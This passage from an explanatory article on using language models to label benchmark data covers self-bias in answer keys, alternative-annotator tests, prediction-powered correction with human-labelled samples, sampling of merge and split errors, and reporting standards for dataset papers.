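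Training can also make a tested model resemble the labeller. Asgarov and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on the automatic labels and tested it on labels from the same process. Its F1 on pairs of descriptions that refer to the same event rose from 27% to 100%. This is the study's closest result to a test of coreference, but there were only 37 such pairs. The model may have learned either to recognise repeated events or to reproduce how the automatic process labels them. Only the human labels could distinguish these explanations, but the annotators gave matching pairs of events the same relation only 41% of the time.

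### How builders can limit the harm

A model can still help to build a benchmark, because human labels have errors too and a strong model may make fewer. If model A in the first example were 99% accurate and B 99.5%, B would score 98.5% on A's labels. The distortion would be small, but A would still rank above the more accurate B. Better labelling reduces self-bias, but even a small bias can change the ranking of models that are close in accuracy.

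Independent human labels are the best protection, because they keep the builder's mistakes from carrying over into the answer key. They are expensive for a whole dataset but often affordable for a test set. Labelling five films for *NEST* took about 40 hours and cost about $600. At that rate, 50 films would take 400 hours and cost about $6,000, which is modest for a benchmark whose automatic labelling and checking used about 100 billion tokens.

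If people can't label the whole test, a builder can leave the labelling model out of the ranking, as STAGE did, and flag closely related models. Using several labelling models from different families also helps, as long as they don't all tend to merge or all tend to split.

Merge-or-split labels have an advantage over translations and role-playing because a program can score them by comparing clusters or scene boundaries with the answer key. The builder can therefore avoid the self-bias that a model judge could introduce.

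Excluding a model that helped build a benchmark from its ranking also works only as long as later users exclude it too. STAGE's ranking omits DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but anyone who downloads the benchmark can test that model or its successor and publish the score next to those of the eight ranked models. A benchmark should therefore list which model wrote, labelled, filtered and judged each part of it alongside the scores.

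## How can a builder test a model's labels and correct for their errors?

Readers who know which model made each label can watch for possible bias, but they can't tell how many labels are wrong. To estimate that, the builder needs people to label a sample independently. The builder then has to decide whether the model is accurate enough, given how often people agree with each other on the task. An accuracy of 85% is poor if they nearly always agree, but excellent if they often disagree.

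### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the human annotators themselves as the standard. A model passes if it matches the rest of a group about as well as a member of the group does. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the test then has six steps:

1. Leave out one person, say Ben.
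2. For each item, count how many of the other people chose Ben's label and how many chose the model's. Whoever has the higher count is closer to the group on that item, and equal counts are a tie.
3. Compute the share of items on which the model did at least as well as Ben, and the share on which Ben did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract a margin from Ben's share, because a model costs far less than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
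5. Use a t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly higher than Ben's reduced share. If it is, the model beats Ben.
6. Do the same for every other person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the model is closer to the group on 8, Ben is closer on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 88% and Ben's is 92%. Subtracting a margin of 0.15 lowers Ben's share to 77%, so the model beats him. A model can therefore "beat" a person while being slightly worse than that person.

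The choice of margin can determine whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models on ten datasets, nearly all the models failed with margins below 0.05 and nearly all passed with margins above 0.3. A builder should choose the margin before seeing any results and explain the choice.

Ties can let a poor model pass the test when one label is very common. In one of the datasets, people rated the factual consistency of summaries and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B passed the test on this question because it also gave the top score most of the time, although its ratings across the dataset correlated only weakly with people's (0.12). The same problem can arise with merge-or-split decisions. A model that answered "different" for every pair of mentions would tie with people on almost every pair, and it could pass without finding a single match.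 Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

### When different people label different items

Large projects often divide the work among many annotators, so no group of three has labelled the whole sample. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version for such projects, which needs at least three human labels per item, from any annotators.

A program draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It computes Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one label in each set of three with the model's, and computes alpha again. It repeats this process several hundred times. The model passes if the replacement raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the rounds. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.70, disagreement is 0.30, so alpha must stay above 0.67 after the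 replacement.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. The result depended more on the task than on the model, though Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets.

One dataset, a collection of photographs, came with correct labels from another source. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test can identify a competent annotator, at least where correct answers are clear. About 100 items were often enough. In simulations, 88% of the models that were better than the people passed with 100 items, and 98% with 200.

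When a model labels poorly, improving the guidelines may help more than changing the rest of the prompt. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024), assistants labelled a sample, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines until they agreed on a fresh sample at the first attempt. With the revised guidelines, a model's kappa with human labels rose by 0.1 to 0.5 on six tasks. Changes to the rest of the prompt made no clear difference in the one task where the researchers tried them. The comparison somewhat favours the revised guidelines, because the human labels also followed them.

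### What a pass proves

If a model agrees with the other annotators as well as another person would, paying another person adds little. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement rose when the model's label replaced a human one. The tests also require evidence from the builder's own task, which is much better than evidence from someone else's.

But matching a typical annotator is a modest standard for a benchmark, because gold labels often come from several people and an adjudicator, who together make fewer mistakes than one annotator. Passing the test is therefore a good reason to use a model as the third annotator, but a much weaker reason to let it replace all three annotators and the adjudicator.

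A pass also proves little if the human annotators are bad at the task. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could choose weak annotators to make a model look good. They advise reporting how well the annotators agreed and, if agreement was low, using a margin below 0.1 and more items. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, so they recommend their test only when alpha is at least 0.2. That is far below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Labels from a group with such low agreement would make a poor answer key, whether or not a model had replaced one of the annotators.

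Neither test can detect errors that the model and the people share. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a model's agreement with human labels can rise either because the model becomes more accurate or because it makes more of the same mistakes. In one of their tasks, sorting remarks from customer-service conversations by intent, most models agreed more with people who had only read the guidelines than with people who had helped write them, although the first group agreed far less among themselves (kappa 0.23, compared with 0.61 for the second group). The researchers attribute this to the readers and the models misunderstanding the guidelines in similar ways.

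The same could easily happen with a novel. If the annotators and the model see only one page around each mention of Smith, and nothing on those pages shows that there are two Smiths, they will all treat the two as one character and agree perfectly. To find such errors, the builder needs somebody who has read the whole book to label part of the sample.

### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

Even a model that passes can mislead a researcher who uses its labels to compare groups. To measure how often this happens, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 models and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, with human labels and with each set of model labels.

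About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models in the study, including GPT-4o, and about half were wrong with the smallest models. The 31% averages two error rates. When the human labels showed no significant difference between the groups, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

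Labelling errors distort a comparison when they are more common in one group than in the other. Suppose a researcher counts the characters in family sagas and in sea stories. A model that merges people with the same surname will undercount the characters in the sagas, which could create a false difference between the genres even if the great majority of its labels are right.

A researcher can also easily cheat by choosing a model and prompt that give the desired result, which is why Baumann and colleagues call the problem "LLM hacking". For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, a researcher could have found a combination that produced a false one. This was still possible for 70% with only the seven best models to choose from.

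Current models make fewer mistakes, so the 31% figure is probably too high for them. In some of the wrong conclusions, the results from human and model labels fell just on opposite sides of the significance threshold, but in 58% to 66% the two estimates clearly differed. High agreement among people did not make wrong conclusions less likely, and passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee sound ones.

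### Correcting a total with a human-labelled sample

A builder can often correct a figure without finding every wrong label behind it. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, combines the model's labels for all items with human labels for a random sample. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

corrected average = average of the model's labels on all items + average of (human label − model's label) on the sample

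Suppose a model compares 10,000 pairs of records and calls 12% of them matches. People then label a random 400 of these pairs. The model called 48 of the 400 matches, but 12 of those were not matches and it missed 4 real ones, so the true number is 40. The model's figure is two percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 pairs is 12% − 2% = 10%.

The corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 10%, but with a margin of about three points, and people would have to label roughly 900 pairs to match the corrected estimate's precision. The model was wrong on 4% of the sample here. If it were wrong on about 9%, the simple correction would be no more precise than the human labels alone.

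Design-based supervised learning, introduced by Egami and colleagues in 2023, also works when people check some kinds of items more often than others. The builder has to know each item's chance of being selected for checking, which can't be zero. If people check one in ten merges and one in a hundred splits, each wrong merge they find counts as ten wrong merges, and each wrong split counts as 100 wrong splits.

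The same calculation can remove self-bias from a benchmark score. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 100% on its own labels. If people independently relabel 400 random questions, the model will score about 90% on those, and the correction lowers its overall score by about ten points. This works for scores that are simple averages over questions, but a cluster score such as B-cubed needs a more complicated calculation. The builder still won't know which of the remaining labels are wrong.

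Corrections performed less well in Baumann and colleagues' study than in this example. Mixing model labels with some human ones, without correction, produced false differences in 30% to 38% of cases. The rate was around 10% with 100 human labels alone, and about the same with the corrected estimates. But the corrected estimates missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, in some settings by 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels alone, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, which was better on average than any method that used a model. When people can label enough items to answer the question, the model's labels may add nothing.

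### Which merges and splits to check

A builder can apply these methods to whole documents or to pairs of mentions. Calderon and colleagues' test works with any measure of similarity between two annotations, so it could compare complete clusterings of a document by their B-cubed F1. For whole documents, the t-test needs at least 30 that three people have labelled in full. That is feasible for short stories but hardly for novels, where pairs are more practical.

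Randomly chosen pairs make a poor sample. In a novel with 100 characters and ten mentions of each, only 4,500 of the 499,500 pairs belong together, so a random 200 would contain about two true matches. It is better to sample the model's merges and splits separately, and to separate nearby pairs from distant ones. A check of such a novel might give these results:

| Pairs | Number | Checked | Wrong | Estimated errors |
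|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, same chapter | 1,500 | 100 | 1 | 15 |
| Merged, different chapters | 3,000 | 100 | 12 | 360 |
| Kept apart, similar names or descriptions | 4,500 | 100 | 4 | 180 |
| Kept apart, nothing obvious in common | 490,500 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The error rate for all merges is 8%, but a builder who checked only merges within a chapter would report 1%. Builders may be tempted to leave out distant pairs because they take longer to check.

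The last row is misleading. According to the table, the model found 4,125 true pairs and missed 180, a recall of 96%. But the novel has 4,500 true pairs, so the other 195 must be among the 490,500 pairs in the last row, and the real recall is 92%. A sample of 100 from that row has only about a 4% chance of containing one of them. To find such pairs, like "Anna" and "the doctor", the builder can sample whole characters instead of pairs.

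### How large the sample should be

Checking 100 labels by hand gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. The hand checks of GPTKB 2.0 found no errors in 100 labels that kept namesakes apart and nine errors in 100 labels that merged aliases. The first result is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%, since a random sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time at that rate. The second is compatible with a rate of roughly 5% to 16%. Finding 36 errors in 400 labels would narrow that range to about 7% to 12%, so halving the uncertainty requires checking about four times as many labels.

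These ranges assume that the items are independent, but pairs from the same novel are not, so the builder should calculate the final intervals by resampling whole documents. The formula for the effective number of judges also helps plan the sample. Suppose errors on pairs from the same novel have a correlation of 0.1. Then 20 pairs from each of 20 novels are equivalent to 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 138 independent pairs, while four pairs from each of 100 novels are equivalent to about 308. Both plans use 400 labels, but the second requires people to become familiar with five times as many books.

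The builder should also use one sample to choose the prompt and another to measure its accuracy. If 20 prompts were all 90% accurate and made independent errors, the best would typically score about 95% on a sample of 100. Real prompts share many errors, so the overestimate would usually be smaller, but a fresh sample avoids it.

### When the model is retired

A builder may need the labelling model again after publication, to add new texts or investigate a disputed label, but its provider may have withdrawn it by then. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Cheng and colleagues point out that nobody outside the provider can recreate a retired model and that its successor may label differently. Human annotators leave too, but a builder can train new ones with the same guidelines.

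Their solution is a backup model with open weights, which anyone can download and keep. *A Methodological Guide* also recommends considering such models when long-term archiving matters. The builder runs both models on the same human-labelled sample and tests whether one matches the human labels more often. Cheng and colleagues tried nine tasks, and whenever a closed model did best, they found an open one with no statistically detectable difference in performance.

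This doesn't prove that the models are interchangeable. Suppose two models label a sample of 200 items, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the items. The margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is then about six points, so a real difference of five points could easily go unnoticed. For a stricter check, a builder can set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require the whole confidence interval to stay within it.

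Two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. If the original model tends to merge characters and the backup tends to split them, the texts labelled by the backup will follow a different convention from the rest of the dataset. The builder should therefore compare the two models on false merges and false splits separately, and record which model labelled each text.

### What a dataset paper should report

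Both Baumann and colleagues and Calderon and colleagues recommend details to publish. The table combines the main ones with those that merge-or-split labels require.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions, dates, settings and prompts, including those the builder tried and rejected, and the task each model performed |
| People | Their number, expertise and training, what they saw before deciding, and how well they agreed |
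| Replacement test | The number of items, the margin and the reason for it, and the result |
| Sample | How the builder selected documents and pairs, each pair's chance of selection, and how many pairs were distant |
| Errors | False merges and false splits separately, with confidence intervals based on whole documents |
| Unsettled cases | How many there were and how the scoring treats them |
| Files | Guidelines, code, the model's original answers, and every person's labels before adjudication |

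Much of this can go in an appendix or the files that accompany the dataset. The separate human and model labels for the checked sample are especially valuable because readers can use them to recalculate the error rates or repeat the replacement test with a stricter margin.
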